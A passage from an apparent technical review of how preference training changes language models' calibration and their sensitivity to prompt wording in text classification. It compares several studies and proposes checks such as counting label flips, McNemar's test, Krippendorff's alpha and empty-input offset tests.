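The starting model's scores help explain this. On AG News, the most confident nine-tenths of its answers already had an average score of 1.000, so training could hardly sharpen them further. GRPO and DPO raised average confidence across all articles only from 0.99 to nearly 1.00, but accuracy rose by three to four points, so the gap between the two narrowed, as it did for Llama3-8B in the experiments by Leng's team.

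In the experiment, supervised tuning removed most of the model's existing overconfidence, while GRPO and DPO left most of it in place. This doesn't show that GRPO or DPO would make a calibrated model overconfident. A better test would apply them to the model after supervised tuning.

Xie's team also suggest that reinforcement learning explains the overconfidence of released models, since it is the last training stage for nearly all of them. But GLM-4-9B, a released model they tested, had an ECE of only 0.016 to 0.086 on the four classification tasks. If it was also trained with reinforcement learning, then that training doesn't always make a model overconfident.

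### Supervised tuning as a repair

Xie and colleagues started with a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so they recommend a short round of supervised tuning to restore its calibration. For classification, they trained it on the correct labels. For maths and trivia, they sampled the model's own answers and trained on the correct ones, so that training would change its style less. Maths accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.6% with the model's own answers, but fell to 83.1% with the dataset's original solutions.

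Supervised tuning also made confidence thresholds more useful. The team built a system that looks up documents when the model's confidence in a trivia answer is below a threshold. For the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because few of its confidence scores lay between those values. After supervised tuning, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. A firm that sends uncertain labels to human reviewers would gain similar control over the reviewers' workload.

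This repair needs correct answers for each task, and the researchers tested it only on tasks the training covered. It may not help with a labelling scheme the developer never anticipated.

### Which results apply to human preferences?

In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the reward always depended on whether an answer was correct, and that kind of reward tends to produce sharpening. A reward model trained on people's choices between assistant replies may score one label higher regardless of which is correct, so it could cause a label offset instead.

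The formula for the optimum applies to any source of reward, because it depends only on β and the difference in reward, but the amount of sharpening in the experiment doesn't carry over to other sources. Many chat models are also trained with both kinds of reward, so comparing an instruction-tuned version with the final release can't show which kind changed the scores.

### Why the studies disagree

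Part of the disagreement arises because Leng's team measured written ratings and Zhu's team measured token probabilities. A model could have the same label probabilities after training and still write "10" more often, so the higher ratings that Leng's team found don't contradict the stable probabilities that Zhu's team found.

The effect also seems to depend on whether training covers the output being measured. Llama3-8B's stated confidence rose much more when some training prompts asked for a rating. Similarly, He and colleagues made a model overconfident on MMLU by using DPO to train it to choose option letters on a much easier task. Zhu's team and Mukobi's team found little change in label probabilities after preference training on ordinary instructions and questions.

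The studies trained their models with different intensity, which makes their results harder to compare. Leng's team made one pass through about 20,000 prompts, with β starting at 0.01 for Llama3-8B and 0.05 for Mistral-7B, while Zhu's team trained only weights added to the model. These experiments don't show whether more intensive reinforcement learning does more lasting damage, as Kadavath and colleagues warned it might.

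The four studies compared models with 4 to 8 billion parameters before and after training, so size is unlikely to explain why their results disagree. Size might help explain why GPT-4's ECE rose about tenfold, but OpenAI's figures cover all of post-training, so the rise could have come from instruction tuning, preference training or both.

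## Does the same item get a different label when the wording or context changes?

Studies disagree about whether chat models are more sensitive to wording than their base versions. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that they are, from a comparison of the answers two versions of Llama 2 7B gave to paraphrased questions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for almost every pair of models tested.

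Two other studies got mixed results. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of tuning depended on the type of prompt change. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) looked specifically at text classification and found that accuracy varied less between prompts after tuning in some cases and more in others.

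| Study | Change to the prompt | Measure | Chat version compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Paraphrased questions | Variation among sampled answers | More sensitive |
| Qin and colleagues | Capitals and punctuation, with a further test on paraphrases | How groups of words affect the score of the correct answer | Less sensitive in 14 of 15 pairs |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | Spelling, template or paraphrase | Probability of the model's own reply | Mixed |
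| Pecher and colleagues | Different prompts for the same task | Spread of accuracy over ten prompts | Mixed |

All four studies compare base models with released chat models, so they measure the combined effect of instruction tuning and preference training. None of them bases this comparison on changes in an item's label, which a user would notice. Except for the spread of accuracy, their measures can change even when the model's preferred answer to every item stays the same.

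### Variation between paraphrases

Cox and colleagues took 1,000 factual questions from each of two sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and paraphrased each one. For example, "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" can become "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They drew 12 answers per question, divided equally among the paraphrases. They then turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar numbers. The variance of these numbers has two parts:

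total variance = variance between paraphrases + average variance within a paraphrase

The sensitivity ratio is the variance between paraphrases divided by the total variance. A model whose answers didn't depend on wording would still have a ratio above zero, because the averages of small samples differ by chance. The researchers therefore use a baseline of one divided by the number of answers per paraphrase.

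| Paraphrases | Answers to each | Baseline | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 16.7% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 25.5% | 32.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 25.0% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 3 | 33.3% | 44.2% | 46.3% | 40.3% | 43.9% |
| 6 | 2 | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.5% | 53.4% | 54.6% |

The chat version had the higher ratio in all eight comparisons.

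Cox and colleagues also tested how well the variation among the 12 answers separated right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, sampling from six paraphrases instead of one wording raised this ranking measure from 79.2% to 83.6% for the chat version, but only from 87.5% to 88.1% for the base version. Sampling from a single wording had missed some of the chat version's uncertainty.

However, neither result shows that the chat version changed its preferred answer more often, because sharpening can also raise the ratio without changing any preferred label. Suppose the label "positive" has a probability of 0.70 under one wording and 0.30 under another in a two-label task. If "positive" counts as 1 and "negative" as 0, the difference between the wordings accounts for 16% of the variance. Sharpening by 2.5 changes the probabilities to 0.89 and 0.11 and raises that share to 62%.

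### Identical answers can raise the ratio

The formula that Cox and colleagues used includes a small constant, so that the ratio exists even when the answers don't vary:

ratio = (variance between paraphrases + 0.0001) ÷ (total variance + 0.0002)

If a model gives the same answer all 12 times, both variances are zero and the ratio is 50%. With two paraphrases, that is three times the baseline, even though the wording made no difference.

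This could explain much of the gap between the two versions if the published ratios are averages over questions. Suppose that the base version gave 12 identical answers to 52% of the TriviaQA questions and the chat version did so for 64%, and that wording had no effect on the rest. With two paraphrases, the ratios would be 34.0% and 38.0%, exactly as reported. With three, they would be 38.0% and 41.0%, close to the reported 38.0% and 40.7%. The 52% and 64% are hypothetical, but they show that a chat model could look more sensitive to wording just because it gives identical answers more often.

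The problem disappears with six paraphrases, because identical answers give 50%, the same as the baseline. The base version exceeds the baseline by 2.8 points on TriviaQA and 3.4 on Natural Questions, and the chat version exceeds it by 3.5 and 4.6. The chat version still looks more sensitive, but only by about one point, which sharpening could explain.

### How groups of words affect the answer

Qin and colleagues studied how models use the words in a question. They gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and from ARC, which covers school science. They used five prompt templates that differed only in details such as whether they wrote "Answers" or "ANSWERS" and "A." or "A)". For each template, they hid different combinations of words from the question and options, and recorded the log-odds of the correct answer each time.

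From these scores they calculated interactions, the effects that groups of words have jointly. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. Their interaction is

score with both words − score with only "green" − score with only "hand" + score with neither

Larger groups follow the same pattern of additions and subtractions. The researchers rescaled the interactions so that the largest had a size of 1, and kept those larger than 0.1 under at least one of the two templates they were comparing. For each interaction they calculated

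change = |effect under one template − effect under the other| ÷ average size of the two effects

The sensitivity score is the average change in effect over interactions, pairs of templates and questions. It is 0 if every effect stays the same and 2 if every effect changes sign. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, putting "Answers" in capitals moved the joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" from 0.624 to 0.608, which scores 0.03 on this scale. The joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.518 to −0.059, which scores the maximum of 2 because the sign changed.

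The chat version had a lower score than its base version in 14 of 15 pairs, and the average reduction over all 15 was 0.09. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.716 | 1.691 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.507 | 1.433 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.655 | 1.473 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.752 | 1.631 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.578 | 1.368 |
| OLMoE 7B | 1.711 | 1.723 |

The smallest differences depend on the cut-off for counting an interaction. With a cut-off of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the chat version of Qwen1.5-MoE also scores slightly higher than its base version. At 0.20, OLMoE is no longer an exception.

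Qin and colleagues then tried larger changes on Dolly-15k, a collection of written instructions that includes some classification tasks. They paraphrased the instructions or reordered their parts, and the chat versions were again less sensitive. They credit supervised fine-tuning, but they tested released chat models, which have usually had preference training as well.

### What the interaction score can miss

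Even the best of the 50 models scored 1.268, which for a single interaction is equivalent to one template giving an effect more than four times as large as the other. Most of the larger interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same, so a chat model could score lower than its base version without flipping labels less often. Still, models with lower scores tended to answer more consistently across templates.

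The score is also unaffected by one of the most direct causes of label flips, an offset that depends on the wording. Suppose that putting "Answer" in capitals lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.5, whichever words are hidden. That could easily flip a label. But in the calculation for "green" and "hand", the log-odds fall by 0.5 in all four terms. The formula adds two of these terms and subtracts the other two, so the change cancels out, as it does for any larger group of words. If preference training created offsets like this, the interactions would stay the same.

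A simpler internal measure gave no consistent result. Qin and colleagues compared, across templates, the model's final-layer activations, which are the numbers it uses to compute its next token. The activations were more similar in direction for the chat version in only seven of the 15 pairs. They consider this measure too coarse, because a small internal change may flip the answer while a large one may leave it unchanged.

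### Accuracy over ten prompts

Pecher and colleagues' experiment is the closest to ordinary text labelling. They tested base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B on three tasks: classifying film reviews by sentiment (SST2), classifying news articles by topic (AG News) and answering exam questions (MMLU). Each task had ten instruction prompts, which described the task and listed the permitted labels, and ten minimal prompts, which did neither.

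This table gives selected results based on label scores. Each entry is the average accuracy over ten prompts, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | Task | Prompts | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sentiment | Minimal | 69.2% (7.3) | 84.8% (4.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | News topics | Instruction | 62.9% (5.0) | 70.4% (3.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Exam questions | Minimal | 43.6% (14.4) | 51.2% (20.7) |
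| Llama 3.1 8B | Exam questions | Instruction | 57.0% (0.6) | 68.9% (0.7) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | News topics | Instruction | 42.9% (7.6) | 50.8% (13.4) |
| Llama 2 13B | News topics | Minimal | 60.5% (7.6) | 61.6% (3.8) |
| Llama 2 13B | News topics | Instruction | 49.4% (3.8) | 70.4% (1.3) |
| Llama 2 13B | Exam questions | Minimal | 37.6% (12.3) | 45.6% (15.2) |
| Llama 2 13B | Exam questions | Instruction | 41.6% (2.2) | 55.6% (0.8) |

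The chat versions were more accurate in every row, but their accuracy didn't always vary less between prompts. With only ten prompts, the standard deviations are uncertain by roughly a quarter, so a change from 5.0 to 3.7 could depend on which prompts the researchers chose. Some of the increases were larger. For example, the standard deviation for Llama 3.2 on news topics nearly doubled, even though the prompts described the task.

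A large standard deviation in scores across prompts means that some labels must have flipped. If the scores from ten prompts have a standard deviation of 20.7 points, the best and worst must differ by at least 39 points. The chat version of Llama 3.1 must therefore have given different answers to at least 39% of the exam questions under those two prompts. The same calculation gives at least 27% for the base version. The true figures could be much higher for both.

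Pecher and colleagues warn that the chat versions' training data may have included the datasets in the experiment. If so, that could explain some of the improvement, and the results would be weaker evidence about a labelling scheme that the developer never anticipated.

### Prompts that leave the task unclear

The minimal prompts caused much of the variation because they did little to elicit a label. Under these prompts, the base Llama 3.1 model assigned about 2.5% of its probability to the two sentiment labels combined and about 0.05% to the four news topics combined. The instruction prompts raised these totals to 53% and 32%. The rescaling described earlier can turn even a tiny total into ordinary-looking label scores, so comparing those scores may tell us very little.

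Pecher and colleagues split the base version's exam results on the ten minimal prompts by whether the answer letters received more or less probability than average. Accuracy averaged 52.7% when the letters received more probability and 22.4% when they received less, which is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The overall average of 43.6% implies that the first group had seven prompts and the second had three.

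This suggests why the standard deviation grew after tuning. If the chat version scored 64% on seven prompts and still 22% on the other three, its average would be 51.4% and its standard deviation about 20, close to the actual results. Tuning could therefore have increased the spread by improving accuracy on the prompts that already worked, without making the model more erratic on the others.

The base models' internal activations contained better information about the correct label than their answers did. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the correct label from the activations at each layer. For the Llama 3 models, the classifier was most accurate around layer 20 and less accurate in the last layers. At the best layers, it was only slightly less accurate with minimal prompts than with instruction prompts. Much of the information needed for the answer seems to have been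 present under either kind of prompt, but an unclear prompt often kept it from appearing in the output.

### Written answers

Reading the label from the model's text gives a different picture of some models. These are the results with instruction prompts:

| Model | Task | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sentiment | 72.7% (21.3) | 91.3% (1.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | News topics | 50.8% (9.4) | 68.0% (5.2) |
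| Llama 3.2 3B | Sentiment | 64.3% (10.4) | 71.1% (19.5) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | News topics | 33.7% (4.2) | 41.6% (11.5) |
| Llama 2 13B | News topics | 38.5% (8.4) | 67.4% (10.6) |

Whether tuning appears to have made Llama 2 steadier on news topics depends on the method used to read its answers. The standard deviation of accuracy fell from 3.8 to 1.3 points with label scores but rose from 8.4 to 10.6 points with written answers.

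The written results also include failures to give a usable label. The researchers searched each answer for the permitted labels and counted it as wrong if it contained none or more than one. A prompt that led the model to discuss two possible topics could therefore lower its accuracy even if its final choice was correct.

### Changes in the probability of a reply

Chatterjee and colleagues wanted a measure that works for both multiple-choice questions and open-ended requests. For each prompt, they made 20 versions with spelling errors, 20 with different templates and 20 paraphrases. Their index, POSIX, takes the model's reply to one version and asks how much its probability changes under another:

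change = |log(probability under the other version ÷ probability under the original version)| ÷ tokens in the reply

POSIX averages this figure over all pairs of versions, in both directions, and then over all prompts. Dividing by the number of tokens makes short and long replies comparable. Suppose two versions of a question both lead the model to write the single token "B", with probability 0.8 under one and 0.4 under the other. The change in log probability is log 2, or 0.69, in each direction, even though the answer is the same.

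Each entry in the table below gives the index for the base version, followed by the index for the chat version. Alpaca is a set of open-ended instructions.

| Model | MMLU, templates | MMLU, paraphrases | Alpaca, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.120 → 0.809 | 0.160 → 0.135 | 0.252 → 0.660 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.106 → 1.048 | 0.110 → 0.134 | 0.249 → 0.413 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.222 → 1.464 | 0.108 → 0.126 | 0.242 → 0.296 |
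| OLMo 7B | 1.672 → 1.499 | 0.189 → 0.831 | 0.281 → 0.633 |

Three of the four chat versions were less sensitive than their base versions to changes in an exam question's template, but three of the four were more sensitive to paraphrases of the question. On open-ended requests, all four were more sensitive to paraphrases.

Sharpening can raise POSIX without adding label flips. For the earlier pair of wordings that scored a review at 0.55 and 0.45, sharpening by 2.5 raises the index from 0.20 to 0.50. When both wordings strongly favour the same label, sharpening lowers the index, for example from 0.05 to less than 0.01 for scores of 0.95 and 0.90. A rise or fall in POSIX is therefore not evidence that the number of flips rose or fell.

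The index also depends on words other than the label. For the exam questions, the researchers had the models generate five tokens. A chat model that begins "The correct answer is" uses most of these before it names a letter, so the index may largely reflect how the prompt affects the model's opening words.

### An attempt to separate the two stages

Chatterjee and colleagues' chat models had undergone both instruction tuning and preference training. To study instruction tuning alone, they trained the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions, and compared the resulting models with the released chat versions.

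| Test | Llama 2, FLAN only | Llama 2, chat | Mistral, FLAN only | Mistral, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, spelling errors | 0.113 | 0.082 | 0.140 | 0.105 |
| MMLU, templates | 0.229 | 0.809 | 0.668 | 1.464 |
| MMLU, paraphrases | 0.163 | 0.135 | 0.187 | 0.126 |
| Alpaca, spelling errors | 0.317 | 0.246 | 0.284 | 0.195 |
| Alpaca, templates | 0.166 | 0.164 | 0.163 | 0.124 |
| Alpaca, paraphrases | 0.267 | 0.660 | 0.278 | 0.296 |

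The chat versions were less sensitive in eight of the 12 comparisons. They were more sensitive to templates on MMLU, a result the researchers attribute to FLAN's many multiple-choice questions and varied templates. They were also more sensitive to paraphrases on Alpaca, although the researchers call the MMLU template result the only exception.

Of the four studies, this comparison comes closest to isolating preference training, but the models aren't matched checkpoints. The chat versions weren't built from the FLAN models, so the instruction data differ too. For example, training on FLAN may have made Llama 2's answers insensitive to multiple-choice formatting that its chat training rarely covered. Instruction tuning could then account for the entire difference of 0.58 on MMLU templates.

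### Adding worked examples

The context around an item can affect its label as much as the wording of the instruction does. Worked examples are the part of that context that these studies tested most. Adding one example substantially reduced the sensitivity score in every model that Qin and colleagues tested this way, and further examples usually helped less.

Adding examples to the prompt can also reverse which version of a model, base or chat, is more sensitive to wording. Chatterjee and colleagues found that with no examples, Llama 2's chat version was less sensitive to paraphrased exam questions than its base version, with an index of 0.135 against 0.160. With one example, both indices fell, but the chat version was now more sensitive, at 0.064 against 0.035. For Mistral, one example reduced the base version's sensitivity to templates from 1.222 to 0.200, but the chat version's fell only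 from 1.464 to 1.387.

This is likely because base models rely more on examples to show them the format. Testing both models without examples could therefore make the base model look unusually sensitive.

In the classification experiments, two examples per label nearly removed the difference in standard deviation between the base and chat versions of Llama 2 13B on news topics. With minimal prompts, the standard deviations were 7.6 points for the base version and 3.8 for the chat version. With examples, they were 1.3 and 1.4, and both versions were about 76% accurate. For Llama 3.1 on sentiment, examples widened the difference, reducing the chat version's standard deviation from 4.0 to 0.4 points but raising the base version's from 7.3 to 20.0.

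When Pecher and colleagues added examples to instruction prompts on news topics, the results for Llama 3.1's chat version barely changed. Its average accuracy went from 70.43% to 70.35%, and its average probability for the label "world" went from 0.2127 to 0.2131. This is puzzling because examples would normally change a model's probabilities more, so these results are weak evidence about whether examples help when the prompt already describes the task.

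The order of the examples can also flip labels, as it did in Verma's experiment with Qwen3-8B. The experiment used only one model, so it can't show whether tuning made this better or worse.

### Chat format and system messages

The markers around a chat message are also part of the context, and Pecher and colleagues found that they generally made written answers more accurate but label scores less accurate. With minimal prompts on exam questions, the markers raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1's written answers from 39.2% to 68.6% and reduced its standard deviation from 16.5 to 1.8 points. With instruction prompts, they lowered the model's label-score accuracy from 68.9% to 63.5%.

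With the markers, Llama 2's label scores gave consistent results across prompts but were useless for classification. On sentiment, accuracy with minimal prompts was 49.08% under all ten prompts, as would happen if the model always chose the same label. The standard deviation was zero, so ranking set-ups by consistency alone would have put this one first.

A system message is a general instruction that a developer places before the user's request. Cox and colleagues sampled GPT-3.5's answers under different system messages and found that combining the answers gave a better guide to which were right, though paraphrasing the question helped more. The experiment didn't include GPT-3.5's base version, so it doesn't show how tuning affected the model's sensitivity to either change.

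None of the four studies compared how base and chat versions respond to changes in option order or in the deployment setting described in the prompt. For example, a prompt might say that the labels will decide which posts a website removes. Preference training could plausibly make a model more cautious in that setting.

### Which results apply to text classification?

Three of the studies tested Llama 2 7B, with mixed results. The chat version was less sensitive than the base version on multiple-choice questions, both in Qin and colleagues' main test and when Chatterjee and colleagues changed templates or paraphrased the questions. It was more sensitive when it wrote open-ended replies in Chatterjee and colleagues' study or short factual answers in Cox and colleagues' study. Labelling is more like multiple choice, because the permitted answers are fixed.

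But the type of task can't explain every disagreement. Qin and colleagues also found that chat versions were less sensitive on open-ended tasks, while Chatterjee and colleagues found that three of four chat versions were more sensitive to paraphrased exam questions.

The choice of measure may explain some of the remaining conflict. The evidence for greater sensitivity comes from Cox and colleagues' ratio and POSIX, and both can rise when a model's probabilities become more extreme. Qin and colleagues' score is much less affected because they rescale the interactions before comparing them. Pecher and colleagues used accuracy calculated from the top label, which is not affected at all. Chat models often give more extreme probabilities than their base versions, so this probably accounts for some of the apparent increase in sensitivity, rather than more label flips.

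Which part of the prompt changes also matters. Cox and colleagues paraphrased the question itself, as did Chatterjee and colleagues in their paraphrase test. In a labelling task, that would be like rewriting the film review being labelled. Pecher and colleagues changed the prompts around each item but left the item alone, as a user does when editing an instruction. Their results are therefore the most relevant to that user, although they cover only three pairs of Llama models and measure accuracy rather than how often labels flip.

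## Which checks would reveal the side effects?

None of the studies described so far counted label flips in the same model just before and just after preference training. A developer who has saved both versions could do so in five steps:

1. Use matched checkpoints. Ideally, also train a copy of the earlier version for equally long on more instruction data, since any further training may change some labels.
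2. Choose the items, the label names and the order of the options in advance, and use them unchanged for both versions.
3. Write several paraphrases of the instruction that keep its meaning, with the same request for an answer format in each. Also vary the context, including the worked examples, their order, the system message and the chat markers.
4. Read each answer both from the label scores and from the written reply. Record the option mass with the scores, and count refusals and unusable replies separately.
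5. Run the same prompt several times to find out how often labels change when nothing in the prompt does.

These steps cover all four meanings of "less predictable", and two of the four measurements don't need correct labels.

| Measurement | Correct labels needed? | Meaning it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items labelled correctly under each wording | Yes | Lower accuracy |
| ECE of the label scores | Yes | Worse calibration |
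| Items whose top label changes with the wording or context | No | Label flips |
| Items whose label changes between identical runs | No | Different answers on repeated runs |

POSIX, the variance ratio and the interaction score can all change even when no label changes. Counting label flips directly also avoids this problem.

### Testing whether flips increased

Suppose a developer tests a model before and after preference training, giving each version the same 1,000 items under two wordings of an instruction. Before the training, 80 items get different labels under the two wordings. Afterwards, 110 do, including 50 of the original 80.

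| | Flips after | Doesn't flip after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips before | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Doesn't flip before | 60 | 860 | 920 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

The 50 items that flipped both times and the 860 that never flipped tell the developer nothing about whether flips became more common. McNemar's test uses only the other 90. If training made no difference to the rate of flips, each of these items would be equally likely to flip only before or only after, so the expected split is 45 and 45. The test statistic is

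(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 10.0

The p-value is about 0.002, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about twice in 1,000 tries. The increase is 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 4.9.

Testing the same items twice makes the comparison more sensitive. If the developer treated the 80 and the 110 as results from two separate sets of 1,000 items, the statistic would be only 5.2 and the p-value about 0.02.

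Accuracy could stay the same even if more items flip between two wordings after training. In a two-label task, an item that flips is right under one wording and wrong under the other. Suppose that before training the model labels 840 of 1,000 items correctly under both wordings and 80 wrongly under both, and that the other 80 flip, with half of them right under each wording. Accuracy is then 88% under each wording. If the numbers after training are 825, 65 and 110, and the flips still split evenly, accuracy is still 88%.

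The p-value applies only to these two wordings and this one training run. With ten wordings, the developer can count an item as flipping if any of them changes its label, as long as both versions of the model get the same ten. To find out whether preference training usually has this effect, the developer would have to repeat the training.

### Flips that have nothing to do with wording

If the developer gets labels by sampling replies at random, some labels will change by chance. Sharpening makes these changes rarer, so a test that samples one reply per wording could find fewer flips after training even if the wording never mattered. The developer can avoid this by using the label with the highest score or, for written replies, the most common label over many runs.

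Hosted models can give different results on repeated runs, even when the user reads their probabilities directly. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options, by sending it the same 500 items from each of five datasets four times. Jev gave the same label for 96.4% to 99.8% of items, depending on the dataset, but exactly the same probabilities for only 19.4% to 87.4%. If 3.6% of labels in the invented example changed just from rerunning the model, that could account for 36 of the 80 flips before training. Models that the researchers ran on their own computer gave identical probabilities when run twice on 50 items, so a developer who runs both versions locally may not have this problem.

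### Prompt stability scoring

*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2026) provides a method and free software for steps 3 and 5. Social scientists who hire people to label texts usually check how well the annotators agree. Prompt stability scoring applies the same check to a language model by treating each run, or each wording of the prompt, as a separate annotator.

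The score is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Observed disagreement is how often two labels for the same item differ. Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from all the labels would differ. Perfect agreement scores 1, and agreement no better than chance scores about 0. Barrie and colleagues use 0.8 as a rule of thumb for good stability.

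In the invented example, 8% of items flip before training and 11% flip after it. If the model uses its two labels equally often, expected disagreement is 50%, so alpha is 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84 before training and 0.78 after. If only 10% of the labels are "hateful" and the rest are "not hateful", expected disagreement is 18%, and the same flip rates give alphas of 0.56 before training and 0.39 after.

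Training that shifts the balance of labels can change alpha even when the number of flips stays the same. If the share of "positive" labels fell from 50% to 20% and the number of flips stayed at 80, alpha would drop from 0.84 to 0.75. A developer who compares two versions of a model should therefore report the number of flips alongside alpha.

Barrie and colleagues measured stability across runs by giving GPT-3.5 the same prompt 30 times for up to 500 items. They measured stability across wordings by having a separate model, PEGASUS, write ten paraphrases of the prompt at each of 25 temperature settings. The paraphrases stay close to the original at low temperatures but may lose its meaning at high ones. The instruction about answer format stayed the same throughout. The experiments covered six datasets with two labelling tasks each and produced about 3.1 million labels.

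For most tasks, repeated runs of the same prompt agreed well. Agreement was lowest when the model guessed whether someone had voted for Biden or Trump from a short profile that left out their party and political views. Paraphrasing the prompt affected agreement more. In seven of the 12 tasks, alpha quickly fell below 0.8 or varied substantially even at relatively low paraphrasing temperatures. These tasks included judging the tone of news articles, the stance of tweets about Trump, and which issue a survey respondent thought most important.

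Some of this instability came from replies in the wrong format. When the researchers removed replies that weren't one of the permitted numbers, stability on the survey question rose sharply. It hardly changed for the short voter profiles, which suggests that the profiles contained too little information to support a stable guess.

The prompts may explain some of the other failures. The instruction in the news prompt is to label an article "positive or negative", but the prompt then includes a third code for neutral. A paraphrase that changes how much weight the model gives the first instruction could easily change how it labels a balanced article.

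Stability also varies by model, though none of the following comparisons isolates the effect of preference training. On party manifestos, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model was less stable than GPT-4o across both runs and paraphrases. GPT-4o-mini was more stable than GPT-3.5 on three of the four tasks that had the lowest scores after filtering, but the two were about equally stable on the short voter profiles.

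The scores for repeated runs also depend on the temperature of the model that assigns the labels, which the researchers set to 0.1 for GPT-3.5. That setting multiplies the log-odds by ten, so a label with a probability of 0.55 comes up about 88% of the time. A user who samples at a temperature of 1 would see much less agreement between runs.

Barrie and colleagues stress that labels with a high alpha can still be wrong. A model that makes the same mistakes under every wording scores 1. If it gives every item the same label, alpha is undefined because observed and expected disagreement are both zero.

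The software's confidence intervals also need care because, according to the appendix, it resamples individual labels as if they were independent, although 30 labels for one item are usually similar. When comparing two checkpoints, it would be better to resample whole items and keep each item's labels together.

The method is cheap enough for routine use. The full set of experiments cost about $158 with GPT-3.5, and a 2% sample costing about $3 reproduced the basic pattern for most datasets.

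### A paraphrase check in use

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to rate how far technology could automate 18,797 work tasks in 124 countries, on a scale from 0 to 3. They counted tasks rated 2 or 3 as "exposed" to automation.

To check the effect of wording, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write three new versions of the instructions that changed the phrasing, sentence structure and section order but kept the definitions and thresholds. They then relabelled 1,000 tasks with each version, without naming a country, and compared the results with the original labels.

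| Comparison with the original labels | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Third rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer on exposed or not exposed | 88.7% | 87.0% | 84.3% |
| Approximate alpha | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The paper does not report these alphas. They were calculated by assuming that about half the tasks were labeled exposed with each rewritten prompt, as they were with the original prompt in this sample, which had equal numbers of tasks from all four levels. On that assumption, all three alphas are below 0.8.

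Garg and colleagues also report that 96% to 98% of the new labels were within one level of the original. This is a lenient measure, because two levels picked at random would be that close 62.5% of the time. It also counts a change from level 1 to level 2 as close, although that change moves the task from "not exposed" to "exposed".

The effect of these flips on the estimated share of exposed tasks depends on their direction. The third rewrite changed about 157 of the 1,000 exposed-or-not labels. This would raise the share by 15.7 percentage points if every label went from "not exposed" to "exposed", but leave it unchanged if equal numbers went each way. The check as described also doesn't rerun the original prompt, so it can't separate the effect of rewording from ordinary variation between runs.

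Changing the model affected the results more than changing the prompt's wording. GPT-5.4-mini, given the original prompt on nearly all the tasks, agreed with Gemini 75.1% of the time on whether a task was exposed. The researchers warn that agreement between prompts or models can reflect shared errors, and they also compared their results with data on actual technology use.

### Finding a label offset with an empty input

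A constant label offset can move the decision boundary without making the model much more sensitive to wording, so counting flips between paraphrases may miss it. Replacing the item with text that contains no evidence for any label can reveal the offset. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a negative and a positive film review as worked examples, then put "N/A" in place of the next review. The model should have given the two labels equal probability, but it gave "positive" 61.8%, an offset of about 0.48 in log-odds.

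An offset like this can make a good classifier look inaccurate. With one prompt, GPT-3 labeled too many reviews positive at the usual threshold of 0.5, but it would have been 94% accurate with a threshold of 0.68.

GPT-3 was a base model, so preference training didn't cause these offsets. Zhao and colleagues traced them to the model's bias towards labels that appear often in the prompt, labels that appear near its end, and labels with common names. When three of four worked examples were positive but the last was negative, a small GPT-3 model labelled nearly 90% of a balanced set of reviews negative. A developer should therefore use the same examples in the same order for both versions of a model, and check how the score for the empty input changes.

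Even a change in that score might come from sharpening rather than a new offset. Multiplying the log-odds by 2.5 would raise GPT-3's 61.8% to about 77%. To separate the two effects, the developer can plot each real item's log-odds after training against its log-odds before, which doesn't require correct labels. If items that used to have log-odds of −1, 0 and 1 now have −3.0, −0.5 and 2.0, the slope of the line gives a sharpening of 2.5, and its height at zero gives an offset of −0.5. Repeating this for each paraphrase would show whether the offset depends on the wording.

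The empty input can give misleading results. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes tasks in which a model judges whether one text follows from another. If both texts are "N/A", the model may decide that the second follows from the first because they are identical. Zhao and colleagues averaged the results from three inputs ("N/A", a mask symbol and an empty string), which makes the result depend less on any one of them but wouldn't solve this problem.

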